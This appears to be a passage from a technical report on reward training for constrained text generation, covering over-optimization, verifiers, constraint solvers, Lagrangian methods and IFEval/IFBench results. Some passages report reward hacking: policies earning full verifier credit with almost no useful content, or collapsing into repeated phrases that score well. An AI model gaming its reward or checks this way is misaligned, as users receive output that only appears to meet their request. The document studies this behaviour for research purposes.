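Researchers have measured this pattern of improvement followed by decline, called over-optimization, in preference reward models. A common design replaces human raters with a large reference model so that experimenters can score any number of outputs. A smaller reward model learns from the reference model's choices, and the policy then trains on the smaller model's scores. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) summarizes the best-known result, from Gao and colleagues (2023). As the policy moved away from the base model, its score from the reference model first rose in proportion to the square root of the KL divergence between them and then fell.

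Aouad and colleagues asked how far a policy can safely move for a given amount of preference data. They derive a rule in which the achievable gain is roughly proportional to

√(min(log M, K))

where M is the number of comparisons used to train the reward model and K is the permitted KL divergence from the base model. At first, K limits the gain. Once K exceeds about log M, the data do, and moving further brings no additional benefit and risks a decline. They tested the rule with a 70-billion-parameter reference model and up to 300,000 comparisons, and it explained 97% to 99% of the variation in the results.

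Because of the logarithm, the gain that the data can support grows very slowly with the number of comparisons. Ignoring constants, doubling that gain requires raising the number of comparisons to the fourth power, for example from a thousand to a trillion. An exact verifier has no such limit, since the ideal satisfaction rate keeps rising as β falls.

A reward model's accuracy on a fixed test set is also a poor predictor of how well it will train a policy. In *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models*, Raychev, Lile and Rafailov (2026) studied creative writing with language-model judges that read two stories and choose the better one. The reference judge had 32 billion parameters and was trained on Reddit votes. Smaller judges learned to reproduce its choices and then supplied the training signal.

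One 4-billion-parameter judge wrote out its reasoning before each choice. Training raised its agreement with the reference judge from 60.0% to 83.2% on pairs of human-written stories. The policy that learned from the trained judge reached an Elo rating of 803, computed from the reference judge's comparisons, and then fell to 501. By that point, a policy that learned from the untrained judge had reached 542. Judges that gave their choice without reasoning were less accurate on the story pairs, but the policies that learned from them reached the higher peak rating in seven of eight matched settings.

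Raychev and colleagues also trained those two types of judge differently, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of reasoning. The reference judge is a learned model, which agreed with the Reddit votes on 79% of held-out pairs. The fall from 803 to 501 therefore measures growing disagreement between two models, and human readers might have rated the stories differently.

### Explicit checks and constraint solvers

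*What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide to reward training, lists the advantages of a verifier: it returns the same score every time, takes almost no compute to run and lets developers work out exactly what the training rewards. A policy can still exploit a rule that omits part of what the user wanted. Yoon, Seo and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnosing and Correcting Reward Hacking in Verifiable Instruction Following*, found responses that earned full credit with almost no useful content. But the verifier penalizes every violation of the coded rule, however fluent or persuasive the text is.

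A verifier usually checks a finished output, while a constraint solver can also check an unfinished one, because it searches for ways to complete it. In constraint programming, the user lists the variables, their possible values and the rules, and the solver eliminates values that cannot belong to any solution. Every solution it returns satisfies the rules, but the solver does nothing to make it resemble good writing or good music.

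Much of the work on combining solvers with reward training concerns music, which has many explicit rules and a style that is hard to define. *Sequence Tutor* (2016), an extension of RL-Tuner, first trained a network to predict the next note of a melody. It then rewarded the network for choosing notes that had a high probability under the original network and for following rules from a composition textbook, such as avoiding excessive repetition. The designers had to choose the penalty for each rule by hand.

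*Combining Reinforcement Learning and Constraint Programming for Sequence-Generation Tasks with Hard Constraints* (Lafleur, Chandar and Pesant, 2022) keeps the original network's probabilities as part of the reward. It replaces the hand-tuned penalties with the number of violated constraints and the marginal probability of each possible note, both computed by a solver. A note's marginal probability is the share of valid completions that use it.

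For example, suppose three notes remain, each C, D or E. Neighboring notes must differ, and the last note must be C. Four endings are valid: C-D-C, C-E-C, D-E-C and E-D-C. The marginal probability of starting with C is therefore one half, and D and E get one quarter each. Without the rule that the last note must be C, all three would be equally good starts. The solver can reward a note for leaving more valid endings long before a verifier could check the finished melody.

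These marginal probabilities resemble S, the probability that the base model would continue an unfinished text into one that passes. However, S weights each completion by how likely the base model is to write it, while the solver counts all valid completions equally. A note can therefore have a high marginal probability because it leads to many valid but unmusical endings, which is one reason to keep the original network's probabilities in the reward.

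Lafleur and colleagues report that the combined method produced melodies that fit both the style of the training music and the rules, which neither the network nor the solver achieved alone. In *An Improved Neuro-Symbolic Architecture to Fine-Tune Generative AI Systems* (2024), Yin, Cappart and Pesant simplified the design to use one solver model instead of two and counted violations more consistently. On the same music task, training converged faster, accuracy improved and the network did better on melodies longer than those in training. In *Shaping Reward Signals in Reinforcement Learning Using Constraint Programming* (2025), they applied a related method to a planning task and found that it shortened training significantly.

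The solver provides better feedback during training, but the trained network can still produce a forbidden note. Guaranteeing that it doesn't requires applying the solver to the output itself. *Towards Sequence-to-Sequence Reinforcement Learning for Constraint Solving with Constraint-Based Local Search* uses the number of violations as the reward during training, then uses a solver to check and repair the trained model's answer.

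Recent language models can also learn musical rules from exact checks alone, with no learned reward model. Liu and Tang (2026), in *Do Language Models Need Music Supervision?*, trained Qwen3-4B, a small open model, to write tunes in a text notation while meeting up to four requirements, such as a key, a meter and a range of pitches. After 300 GRPO updates, the share of tunes that met every requirement rose from 16% to about 80% on a mixed test. On one set of items with four requirements each, it rose from 3.7% to 57.5%, so more than two in five of those harder tunes still broke at least one requirement.

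One of Liu and Tang's verifiers checks a tune's key, and its result is repeatable but only estimates what a musician would hear. A tune's header states its key, but a model could write "D minor" there and compose in another key. Standard software that infers the key from the notes agreed with the header on only 75% of 400 real tunes. Liu and Tang therefore pass a tune only if the header names the requested key and the software infers either that key or its relative, which uses the same notes.

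### Direct comparisons

Few experiments train on both learned and explicit signals for the same constraints. The music studies do not make this comparison. Lafleur and colleagues compare solver-based penalties with hand-tuned ones. *RL-Duet* (2020), a system that improvises an accompaniment, uses a learned reward instead of the more than ten hand-written rules in *Sequence Tutor*.

Ren, He and colleagues (2025) provide the clearest comparison in *Instructions are all you need*. They trained language models on instructions with up to five constraints, using code to check the hard ones and a classifier to judge the soft ones. To train the classifier without human labels, they generated one response to an instruction with a constraint and another to the same instruction without it, then labeled the first compliant and the second noncompliant. These labels are sometimes wrong, because a model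 can violate a constraint it was given or meet the omitted one by chance.

Ren and colleagues then removed the code checks and used the classifier to judge everything. The table compares the scores on IFEval and Collie for a 7-billion-parameter model distilled from DeepSeek R1. Collie is a benchmark of constraints on the structure of text.

| Training | IFEval | Collie |
|---|---|---|
| None | 61.7 | 25.2 |
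| Classifier only | 67.5 | 20.1 |
| Code checks and classifier | 71.7 | 27.0 |

The classifier alone kept more than half of the improvement on IFEval, but on Collie it left the model worse than before training. These results come from one model and one classifier, and a better classifier would presumably narrow the gap. Still, they fit the theory, since a learned signal can help on average while rewarding the wrong outputs for some kinds of constraint.

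Peng and colleagues compared the two approaches as judges before using them in training. Each test item contained an instruction and two responses, and the judge had to pick the one that followed the instruction better. The table gives the percentage of correct choices. "Hard" and "soft" describe the kind of constraint that the worse response violated.

| Judge | Hard | Soft | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
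| Code only | 60.6 | 13.2 | 48.6 |
| Qwen2.5-72B only | 19.7 | 45.3 | 28.6 |
| QwQ-32B only | 31.5 | 48.1 | 37.4 |
| Code and QwQ-32B | 61.3 | 48.1 | 58.1 |

Random guessing would be right half the time, so ties presumably count as errors. Code was nearly twice as accurate as the better language model on hard constraints, and the language models did particularly badly on length and keywords. A current model would probably judge more accurately than QwQ-32B and Qwen2.5-72B, which are old by the standards of late 2026. But a program can count words exactly with very little computation, so there is little reason to use a language model for that.

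### When no rule will do

The same table supports using discriminators for soft items, since code was correct on only 13.2% of them. A program that counts words cannot recognize a formal tone. A developer who wants no insults can check perfectly for a list of banned words, but the list only approximates the requirement. The check will pass an insult that uses none of those words and reject a history lesson that quotes a slur. A classifier with a measured 2% error rate may be much closer to what the developer wants.

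A discriminator's numerical score can also help early in training, because it can rate some failures as closer to passing than others. A pass/fail verifier gives GRPO no signal when a whole group fails. Explicit checks can give partial credit too when a request contains several constraints. Liu and Tang found that 55% of groups provided no signal in the first 50 updates when the reward was 1 for meeting every requirement and 0 otherwise. They based 70% of the reward on the average score across the requirements and 30% on meeting all of them, which raised the share of fully compliant tunes across the whole benchmark from 54.5% to 58.0%.

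*What Broke & Why* advises developers to make a task verifiable whenever they can, for example by changing "keep it brief" to "use at most 100 words". For tasks that can't be made verifiable, a hybrid of learned and explicit checks is the natural solution, and Peng and colleagues' VerIF is a well-documented example.

VerIF's training set contains about 22,000 instructions with an average of 6.2 constraints each. A language model writes short programs in advance to check length, format and keywords, and Peng and colleagues found almost no errors when they inspected these programs. During training, QwQ-32B reads each response and decides whether it meets all the soft constraints. The code and the language model each return 1 or 0, and the reward is the average of their scores.

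Tülu 3 SFT, an open model with 8 billion parameters, followed every instruction on 68.4% of IFEval prompts before training with this reward and on 84.5% after. When Peng and colleagues trained with only the code checks or only the language model, the results were notably worse than with both. They also trained a 7-billion-parameter judge on QwQ-32B's verdicts, which worked about as well as QwQ-32B and takes less compute to run.

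Averaging the two scores can reinforce violations of hard constraints. A response that breaks the word limit in a perfect style earns 0.5, the same as one that respects the limit in the wrong style. If the other responses in its group fail on both counts, its advantage is positive, and training makes the violation more likely. Multiplying the scores would avoid this, because any failure would reduce the reward to zero. *IFDECORATOR* (2025) takes this stricter approach and requires a response to pass every script and every criterion that a language model judges. However, more groups then provide no training signal.

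### Limiting the average number of violations

When the reward includes anything besides the constraint, the developer must also decide how heavily to penalize a violation. The policy can earn more total reward by violating the constraint if the penalty is too light, and training may fail to improve anything else if it is too heavy. Constrained reinforcement learning sets the weight automatically. The developer chooses a limit on the violation rate, and the algorithm adjusts the penalty weight, called a Lagrange multiplier and written λ, until the policy meets the limit.

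Each round of training has four steps:

1. The policy writes outputs, and a verifier or discriminator identifies the violations.
2. The optimizer updates the policy, using the ordinary reward minus λ for each violation.
3. The trainer measures the violation rate of the updated policy.
4. The trainer replaces λ with λ + η × (violation rate − limit), or with zero if the result is negative. The number η sets the size of the adjustment.

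The penalty therefore rises while violations exceed the limit and falls when they drop below it. The table shows an example in which the base model violates the constraint half the time, the limit is 5%, β is 0.1, η is 1 and the constraint is the only source of reward. It assumes the policy reaches its optimum in every round, although real training would be more gradual.

| Round | λ | Violation rate |
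|---|---|---|
| Start | 0 | 50% |
| 1 | 0.450 | 1.1% |
| 2 | 0.411 | 1.6% |
| 3 | 0.377 | 2.3% |
| 4 | 0.350 | 2.9% |
| Eventually | 0.294 | 5% |

After the first adjustment, violations fall well below the limit. The algorithm then reduces the penalty for violations, and the KL penalty moves the policy back toward the base model until 5% of its outputs again violate the constraint, so the limit works as a target in this example.

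*ConstrainedSQL* (Chen, Pham and colleagues, 2025) applied this method to language models that turn questions into database queries. The reward was 1 if the query returned the right result. Five further checks, including whether the response was correctly formatted and whether the query would run, each had to pass in at least 95% of responses. If the failures never coincided, a quarter of all responses could fail a check without any limit being breached.

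The method improved the queries. With 3-billion-parameter models, 82.0% of answers were correct on one version of the standard Spider benchmark, compared with 79.3% for Chen and colleagues' reproduction of an earlier method that relied on hand-designed rewards. Results with 7-billion-parameter models were mixed. On BIRD, another benchmark, the new method scored 61.9%, above the reproduced result of 60.9% but below the 63.1% that the earlier method's developers published. These scores count correct answers, so they are evidence that the method balances several goals well, but little evidence of how strictly it enforces any one of them.

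Setting the limit on the average violation rate to zero does not guarantee that every output complies. The rate can never fall below zero, so λ would never decrease, and it would keep growing as long as the policy made any mistakes. No finite penalty eliminates violations in a softmax policy. Chen and colleagues' theorem about their method also assumes that some policy stays strictly below every limit, which is impossible when the limit is zero.

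An average also doesn't show where the violations occur. A policy that fails every time on 5% of prompts and complies on the rest meets a 5% limit on violations. Similarly, a limit of 1,000 tokens on average length lets a model write 500 tokens half the time and 1,500 the other half. *LACONIC* (2026), which uses a Lagrange multiplier to keep a language model within a length budget, proves that its method settles on a policy that meets the limit in expectation. This helps control the total cost of running a model, but it does not stop a single response from overflowing a form field.

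Training may fail to keep even average violations within the set limit. *Learning When to Act* (2026) tested a Lagrangian method on simulated control tasks, with a violation budget of 0.01. The best saved version had almost no hard violations when balancing a pole on a cart, but 7.95% on a pendulum task and 35.4% when flying a four-propeller drone. By the end of training, the drone figure had risen to 59.35%. A rival method made hard violations impossible by overriding dangerous actions, whereas a penalty only discourages them. These were not text tasks, but the mechanism is the same.

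*Every Sample Counts* (2026) makes the limit stricter by giving each training example its own multiplier, so that good results on easy examples cannot compensate for a failure on a hard one. The method is for supervised fine-tuning, where the examples are fixed. It constrains the model on those examples, but new prompts have no multipliers.

Another approach limits the average over the worst outcomes, a measure called conditional value at risk. *Learning Natural Language Constraints for Safe Reinforcement Learning of Language Agents* (Chua, Wang and Yao, 2025) uses it to prepare a model for unfamiliar or hostile conditions. If the worst 5% of outputs may contain at most 10% violations, the overall violation rate can be no higher than 0.5%, which is a much tighter limit but still above zero.

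Chua and colleagues also learn the constraints from examples of good and bad behavior, so classifier error is again a problem. The multiplier, λ, responds only to violations that the discriminator detects. With the classifier from the earlier example, which misses 2% of violations, λ could fall to zero while the policy kept producing violations that the classifier doesn't detect. Their method recorded no violations in one test in a small text-based navigation game, but that setting is far simpler than open-ended writing.

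## What did reward training achieve on early constrained-generation tests?

Early tests of reward training on hard constraints used language models that are tiny by today's standards. Most used GPT-2 small, which has 117 million parameters. The model that Liu and Tang trained to write tunes has about 34 times as many. The early results are now mainly of historical interest, but they show a lasting trade-off. The training runs that satisfied the constraints most often tended to produce gibberish or repeat the same sentence, while in the runs that kept the text varied, many outputs violated the constraints.

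### Required words in GPT-2

Khalifa and colleagues ran 17 experiments on per-output constraints. Nine required a particular word, such as "Paris" or "amazing". Four required at least one word from a list on a topic such as politics, and four required a classifier to give the text a label such as "very positive". Before training, GPT-2 small wrote the most common required word, "US", in about 0.7% of its texts and the rarest, "amusing", in about 0.006%.

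Their method trains the policy to imitate a target distribution, which for these constraints is the gold distribution. They compared it with three ways of maximizing a reward:

- REINFORCE, the simplest policy-gradient algorithm, with a reward of 1 for a pass, 0 for a fail and no KL penalty.
- REINFORCE with a different reward: the base model's probability of the text if it passes, and 0 if it fails.
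- PPO with a KL penalty, following a 2019 design by Ziegler and colleagues.

The differences were clearest in the "very positive" task, where Khalifa and colleagues drew 10,000 texts from each trained policy. Plain REINFORCE produced strings of approving words such as "High quality performance high quality performance product". The second version wrote "Thank you for supporting the journalism that our community needs!" all 10,000 times. With PPO, that sentence and one other made up 80% of the sample. The policy trained on the gold distribution wrote varied, natural sentences, but its average constraint satisfaction rate across the 17 experiments was still below 100% when training stopped.

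### Why maximizing a reward can collapse the output

The second version of REINFORCE used the base model's probability of each passing text as its reward. The distributional method used the same quantity as a target for how often the policy should write each text. Because the REINFORCE objective gives no credit for variety, its ideal policy writes only the most probable passing text. Korbak (2024), in *Aligning language models with human preferences*, points out that this would happen even if the reward captured human preferences perfectly and training explored every possible text.

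A pass/fail reward scores all passing texts equally, but it does nothing to prevent collapse. Suppose the base model writes one passing text 2% of the time, another 1% of the time, and failing texts otherwise. The gold distribution gives the two passing texts probabilities of two thirds and one third. Partway through training, say the policy writes them 80% and 10% of the time. The last two columns show the factor by which each method multiplies the update for a sampled text. A positive factor makes the text more likely.

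| Text | Base model | Policy | Maximizing reward | Matching the gold distribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text 1 (passes) | 2% | 80% | +0.1 | −0.005 |
| Text 2 (passes) | 1% | 10% | +0.1 | +0.07 |
| Any failing text | 97% in total | 10% in total | −0.9 | −0.03 |

Reward maximization subtracts the average reward, 0.9, from each text's reward, so both passing texts get +0.1. But the policy writes text 1 eight times as often, so text 1 is reinforced eight times as much in total and its lead grows. Distribution matching divides the base model's probability for each text by the policy's, counts failing texts as 0, and subtracts the base model's satisfaction rate, 0.03. This makes text 1 less likely and text 2 more likely. Once the policy writes text 1 two thirds of the time and text 2 one third, the result for both is zero and the updates stop.

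Korbak and colleagues borrowed the subtraction from reward training, where it is a standard way to reduce noise. It mattered most with small batches. When they trained GPT-2 small to write "amazing" using batches of 256 texts, the model reached a satisfaction rate of 50% after about a million samples with the subtraction, but never reached 50% without it.

Rare words are also harder to train on, because a word that appears in one of every 10,000 texts turns up only about once in every five batches of 2,048 texts. Khalifa and colleagues therefore replaced the model that supplies the training samples with the newly trained policy whenever that policy came closer to the target. This sped up training more for rarer words.

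### How far the policies moved

Korbak and colleagues compared the methods on six per-output constraints. The table gives the satisfaction rate, followed by the KL divergence from the base model. The second column gives −log A, where A is the base model's satisfaction rate. This is the smallest divergence a fully compliant policy can have.

| Constraint | Minimum for full compliance | REINFORCE | PPO with KL penalty | Distribution matching |
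|---|---|---|---|---|
| "amazing" | 6.0 | 100%, 78.4 | 82%, 5.9 | 69%, 4.7 |
| "WikiLeaks" | 8.5 | 100%, 117.2 | 68%, 6.0 | 77%, 7.5 |
| Science word list | 2.8 | 100%, 66.7 | 100%, 5.9 | 54%, 2.1 |
| Politics word list | 2.7 | 100%, 65.1 | 100%, 5.9 | 49%, 1.4 |
| Positive sentiment | 2.1 | 100%, 80.1 | 98%, 6.0 | 60%, 1.9 |
| Negative sentiment | 2.1 | 100%, 70.4 | 95%, 6.0 | 51%, 1.6 |

Because of rounding, a reported rate of "100%" could still include one violation in every 200 texts. Even so, REINFORCE clearly learned the constraints, but it badly distorted the base model in doing so. For the word "amazing", it moved 13 times as far from the base model as full compliance required. For "WikiLeaks", it mentioned the word and then repeated "committee chair" until the text ended. One such text appeared 570 times in a sample of 10,000.

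The PPO divergences are all close to 6 because training targeted a divergence of 6. That was more than twice what the word lists required, and the policy satisfied them almost every time. But full compliance for "WikiLeaks" requires a divergence of at least 8.5. At 6.03, no policy could have satisfied that constraint more than about 77% of the time, and PPO reached 68%. A fixed divergence limit that is ample for common words can therefore prevent full compliance for rare ones.

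PPO satisfied five of the six constraints more often than distribution matching did, and lost only a little more variety in this experiment. On the science list, Self-BLEU-5, which measures how much texts share phrases, rose from 0.81 to 0.90 with PPO and to 0.86 with distribution matching. But Korbak and colleagues found PPO's training very unstable, and Khalifa and colleagues found that its output lost most of its variety in 5 of their 17 experiments. Even so, the evidence against reward training with a KL penalty is much weaker than the evidence against reward training without one.

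Distribution matching left between 23% and 51% of texts in violation, partly because it minimizes KL(g ‖ π), a divergence averaged over texts from the gold distribution g. This divergence is high if the policy π underproduces some kinds of valid text, but invalid texts add only −log s, where s is the fraction of the policy's texts that satisfy the constraint. When the required word was "amazing", the 31% of texts without it contributed 0.37 to a total divergence of 2.10. The other 1.73 came from producing valid texts in the wrong proportions, so correcting the proportions could reduce the divergence more than eliminating violations could.

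### Constraints on the whole distribution

The other four tasks set targets for the proportion of outputs with a given feature. Two had only such targets, such as requiring half of all biographies to mention a woman, and two also constrained each output. Korbak and colleagues tested only distribution matching on these four tasks, because rewards on individual outputs are ill-suited to such targets.

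Khalifa and colleagues had earlier trained a version of GPT-2 small on Wikipedia biographies, of which 7.4% were about women according to a rule that counted pronouns. With a target of 50%, distribution matching raised the share to 36.7%. A mixed task kept that target and also required every biography to be about someone in sports. The share of sports biographies rose from 17.5% to 92.9%, and the share about women rose to 31.9%. When the required field was science instead, the share of science biographies rose from 1.2% to 74.7%, and the share about women rose to 28.8%. The method raised every share substantially but did not fully meet any of the targets.

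### Training only on texts that comply

Khalifa and colleagues also tested whether ordinary supervised training would do better. They sampled a million texts from GPT-2 small, which took about 48 hours, and kept the roughly 4,600 that contained "amazing". These are true samples from the gold distribution, so the model could learn from them without a reward. The researchers set aside 500 for validation and trained on the rest.

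When the model predicted the validation texts best, only about 56% of the texts it wrote contained the word. More training raised the rate but made the predictions worse, a sign that the model was memorizing its training texts.

Every training example contained "amazing", but the model still left it out 44% of the time. One likely reason is that the word's probability in the gold distribution depends on the rest of the text. If "amazing" has not appeared by the final position, its probability must be 100% there, and few training texts include this case. Khalifa and colleagues took the result as a hint that some constraints are difficult to impose strictly without moving far from the base model. The evidence is limited because they tested one word on one small model, and more data might have delayed the memorization.

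### CommonGen

Requiring a model to use the word "amazing" in every text is an artificial test because it has no practical use. *CommonGen* (2019) introduced a more natural task, in which the model receives a few everyday concepts and must write a plausible sentence that uses all of them. Given "kid", "room" and "dance", for example, it might write that the kid loves to dance in her own room. The benchmark contains 35,141 sets of concepts and 77,449 human-written sentences, according to *NeuroLogic Decoding* (2020), which used it to compare ways of generating text from GPT-2.

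Using every concept is a hard constraint, which a program can check by reducing each word to its dictionary form. Plausibility is a soft constraint, and early models struggled with it more. *CommonGen* tested several, including UniLM, BART and T5, and found that they wrote grammatical sentences about unlikely events. Given "throw", "ball", "pitcher" and "batter", a later UniLM model wrote "A batter throws a ball to the pitcher", which passes the check but reverses the players' roles.

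Researchers usually report coverage, the average share of concepts that a sentence includes. Coverage is higher than the satisfaction rate unless every sentence includes either all of its concepts or none. If each set has four concepts and coverage is 95%, as many as 20% of the sentences could be missing one.

### Separating the reward from guided decoding

Lu, Zhang and colleagues (2021) tested reinforcement learning on CommonGen in *Constrained Text Generation with Global Guidance*. They trained UniLM for ten passes through the human-written sentences, then used REINFORCE for one more pass. The reward combined a coverage score, weighted 200, with a score for fluency and common sense, weighted 20. Both scores were between 0 and 1.

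The second score measured how predictable the sentence was to GPT-2. To make the score reflect common sense as well as grammar, Lu and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-2 on ConceptNet, a database of everyday facts. This raised the model's accuracy on a test of common-sense judgment from 76% to 83%.

They also changed how the model generates text, using what they call guided decoding:

1. At each word, the program blends UniLM's probabilities with GPT-2's.
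2. Ordinary beam search develops several partial sentences at once and keeps the most probable. The guided version also keeps those that include the most concepts.
3. The program scores the finished sentences for coverage, predictability and length, and returns the best one.

These steps favor sentences that use the concepts but do not force the model to include them. The table shows coverage with and without each part of the method.

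| | Ordinary beam search | Guided decoding |
|---|---|---|
| Supervised training only | 88.68% | 94.38% |
| With reward training | 90.52% | 96.73% |

Reward training alone raised coverage by 1.8 percentage points, and guided decoding alone raised it by 5.7. Together they added 8.05 points, so most of the improvement came from decoding. The most effective step was choosing among finished sentences, which by itself raised the reward-trained model's coverage from 90.52% to 94.62%. This step resembles rejection sampling because it uses an explicit check to compare complete outputs and discards the worse ones.

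Some of the difference between 94.38% and 96.73% may come from the scoring rather than the reward training. When Lu and colleagues scored finished sentences from the reward-trained model, they gave coverage nearly twice the weight they used for the supervised model and gave length much less weight.

However, the reward training was very light, with a learning rate one thousandth of that used in supervised training. Its effect also depended on how Lu and colleagues generated the training samples. Coverage rose when they used beam search but fell slightly, to 87.99%, when they sampled at random.

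In separate runs, rewarding coverage alone raised it to 91.49% but made the sentences less predictable to GPT-2, a sign of worse fluency. Rewarding predictability alone left coverage at 88.60%. Combining the two rewards recovered most of the lost fluency, with coverage about one point lower than when only coverage was rewarded.

Coverage rose much further, to 98.46% with ordinary beam search, when Lu and colleagues continued the reward training on the test's own concept sets, without the human-written answers. This is good evidence that a reward can teach a model to satisfy constraints it has practiced on, but weak evidence about new ones. The sentences still omitted about one concept in 65, and they overlapped less with the human-written answers than before.

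Changing the pretrained model was just as effective. BART reached 97.35% coverage with supervised training alone, higher than UniLM reached with the full method when it was not trained on the test sets.

Reward training may have mainly improved the quality of the sentences. Three volunteers compared sentences from the four versions in the table and picked the best for fluency and for common sense. The version with both reward training and guided decoding did best on both, and the version with guided decoding alone did worst. The sample was only 100 sentences, but it suggests that guided decoding made the supervised model's sentences less natural and that reward training made up for this.

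### Tests on larger models

Later studies reused both tasks with larger models. Kim and colleagues' experiment with Gemma-2B again required the word "amazing", and Ctrl-G, which enforces constraints during generation, was tested on CommonGen. *Evaluating, Understanding, and Improving Constrained Text Generation for Large Language Models* (2023) used CommonGen's 1,497 test sets, which average about four concepts each, to evaluate large language models that had no training on the task. That experiment measures how well a model follows a request in its prompt, but not how much reward training would add.

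The satisfaction rates from the GPT-2 experiments are a poor guide to current models, mainly because the models differ so much in how often they meet the constraint before reward training. GPT-2 small received no instruction to write "amazing" and initially did so in about one text in 400. A current model can be given the requirement in its prompt, and the best models in Dong and colleagues' tests already followed most such instructions. Reward training then has far fewer violations to remove and need not move the policy nearly as far from the base model.

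## How often do models trained on automatic checks follow the constraints they are given?

After training on automatic checks, a small open model followed its constraints in about 90% of prompts when the kinds of constraints were familiar, but in fewer than half when they were mostly unfamiliar. The best current models satisfy the unfamiliar ones about 83% of the time. On long office tasks where about a dozen rules must all hold, the best result in July 2026 was 36%.

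### IFEval and IFBench

Zhou, Lu and colleagues (2023), in *Instruction-Following Evaluation for Large Language Models*, built IFEval from 25 templates for instructions that a short program can check. Many templates have blanks for a number or a word, as in "answer with at most N words". Others ask for a reply that is in JSON, has no commas or is entirely in capitals. To make the 541 prompts, they attached one to three instructions to an ordinary request, used a language model to discard illogical combinations and reword the rest, and edited each prompt by hand.

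In one prompt, the model must give the name, location and year of the first artificial ice rink in fewer than 487 words. A reply that lists John Gamgee, London and 1876 passes because the automatic check only counts the words.

GPT-4 followed every instruction in 76.9% of the prompts in 2023. GPT-5 has since reached 95.9% in Dong and colleagues' tests, so the benchmark now leaves little room for improvement at the top. In *Generalizing Verifiable Instruction Following*, Pyatkin, Malik and colleagues (2025) argue that most models have overfitted to the benchmark's 25 templates. To test this, they built IFBench, which has 58 new templates, some suggested by users and some written to cover skills such as counting and copying. Its 300 prompts mostly add one or two constraints to real requests from WildChat, a collection of people's conversations with ChatGPT.

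GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, both leading models in early 2025, scored below 50% on IFBench. A model passes a prompt only if it satisfies all of that prompt's constraints, according to Stanford AIMS Lab's *IFBench*. One constraint requires two statements for every question in the response. Others ban consecutive words that start with the same letter, or allow only words whose length is a prime number.

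### Strict and loose scoring

Even an exact rule requires a decision about trivial deviations. Suppose an email must end with "P.S. I do like the cake" and the model puts that sentence in bold. The bolding adds asterisks to the raw text, so an exact comparison would fail the email. Zhou and colleagues therefore report two scores. For the strict score, the program tests the response as written. For the loose score, it also tests the seven versions made by removing the asterisks, the first line, the last line or any combination of these, and the response passes if any of the eight versions does.

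These edits can let real violations pass. If a response exceeds a 100-word limit by ten words and its first line contains twelve, the loose check passes it because it can drop that line. The difference was modest for GPT-4, which scored 76.9% on the strict measure and 79.3% on the loose one. The strict score is still the better guide for a hard constraint. Software that requires pure JSON will reject a reply that opens with "Sure, here it is:", even though the loose check would delete that line.

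### Training on the checks

Pyatkin and colleagues call their training recipe IF-RLVR, for instruction following with RLVR. It works as follows:

1. The developer takes a request from an existing training set and appends several constraints, using a list of known conflicts to avoid contradictions.
2. The constraints come from IFEval's 25 templates and from 29 new ones, called IFTrain.
3. The policy writes 16 responses to each prompt, and a program checks every constraint in every response.
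4. The reward is the weighted sum of the checks passed, and GRPO updates the policy.

Most of the experiments used between 60,000 and 100,000 prompts. A run of 2,000 steps took about a day on eight GPUs.

Because the reward is a sum, it gives partial credit. Suppose each satisfied constraint adds 1 to the reward, and four responses to a prompt with five constraints satisfy 4, 3, 3 and 2. The average reward is 3, so the first response has an advantage of +1.41 and becomes more likely, even though it breaks a constraint and would fail the benchmark. Once most responses satisfy all five constraints, a response that satisfies only four falls below the average and becomes less likely.

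For their main experiment, Pyatkin and colleagues started from the version of Tülu 3 8B that had completed supervised training and DPO, but not the round of RLVR that the model's developers ran as the third stage.

| Version of Tülu 3 8B | IFEval | IFBench |
|---|---|---|
| After DPO (the starting point) | 81.1 | 25.5 |
| Finished model | 82.4 | 28.9 |
| After IF-RLVR | 92.2 | 44.6 |

Pyatkin and colleagues also give the final IFBench score as 45.9 in their introduction, a difference of about four prompts out of 300. Training raised the score by 11 points on IFEval and 19 on IFBench. Because the model began with far more failures on IFBench, training eliminated 26% of them, compared with 59% on IFEval.

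The model trained on all 25 IFEval templates, so its 92.2% score measures how well it follows kinds of constraints it practiced extensively. It still failed about one prompt in 13.

| Category | Before IF-RLVR | After IF-RLVR |
|---|---|---|
| IFEval: letter case | 82.9 | 92.0 |
| IFEval: keywords | 79.3 | 95.4 |
| IFEval: length | 68.6 | 89.3 |
| IFBench: counting | 45.3 | 53.1 |
| IFBench: format | 35.2 | 64.3 |
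| IFBench: rules about words | 7.0 | 48.1 |
| IFBench: rules about sentences | 13.3 | 36.7 |

Compliance with length limits rose by more than 20 points but remained the lowest of these IFEval categories. Compliance with rules about words, such as the prime-length rule, rose the most, from almost zero to nearly half.

The recipe also raised the IFBench scores of other models, from 31.3 to 45.9 for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and from 16.7 to 44.6 for an instruction-tuned OLMo 2 model. Models that went straight from pretraining to IF-RLVR did as well or better, scoring 46.6 for OLMo 2, 53.7 for Qwen2.5-7B and 54.1 for Llama 3.1 8B. But these models were also told to reason in writing before answering and were allowed much longer outputs, so the advantage may come from the reasoning.

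Goldstein, Belfer and colleagues (2026) found a similar increase in *LIFT* when they trained Qwen2.5-7B on IFTrain. The model's IFBench score rose from 27.0 to 43.0, but many of its answers became too short to be useful.

### Does the skill transfer to new constraints?

Some IFBench constraints are hard in themselves, such as alternating between words with odd and even numbers of syllables, so unfamiliarity alone does not explain the gap between the scores of 92.2 on IFEval and 44.6 on IFBench.

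Some of the test constraints described as "unseen" also match or closely resemble the training constraints. IFTrain and IFBench both contain a template that requires a given keyword as the m-th word of the n-th sentence. IFBench also requires ten palindromes where IFTrain requires one, and it extends to four keywords an IFTrain constraint that requires one keyword once and another twice. Part of the improvement on IFBench therefore comes from practice on very similar tasks, and a benchmark without this overlap would probably show a smaller improvement.

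Pyatkin and colleagues' experiments with number ranges are a cleaner test because they change only the number in the constraint. For example, a model might be trained on limits of 20 to 40 sentences and tested on limits of 1 to 20. Models trained on ranges that didn't overlap with the test's consistently scored lower on IFEval than models trained on the test's own ranges. If training had taught the general rule "write at most N sentences", the numbers should have made little difference. Training on a wider range that included the test values worked about as well as training on the test's range, and often better. A developer who knows which limits users will request should include them in training.

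The IFEval score fell noticeably when training omitted all constraints on length or all constraints on keywords. Omitting all constraints on letter case or format made almost no difference, and the model still scored about 89.7%. These scores cover the whole benchmark, so strong results in the other categories can hide a large drop in the omitted one. Format was also the starting model's best category, at 94.2%, so training had little room to improve it.

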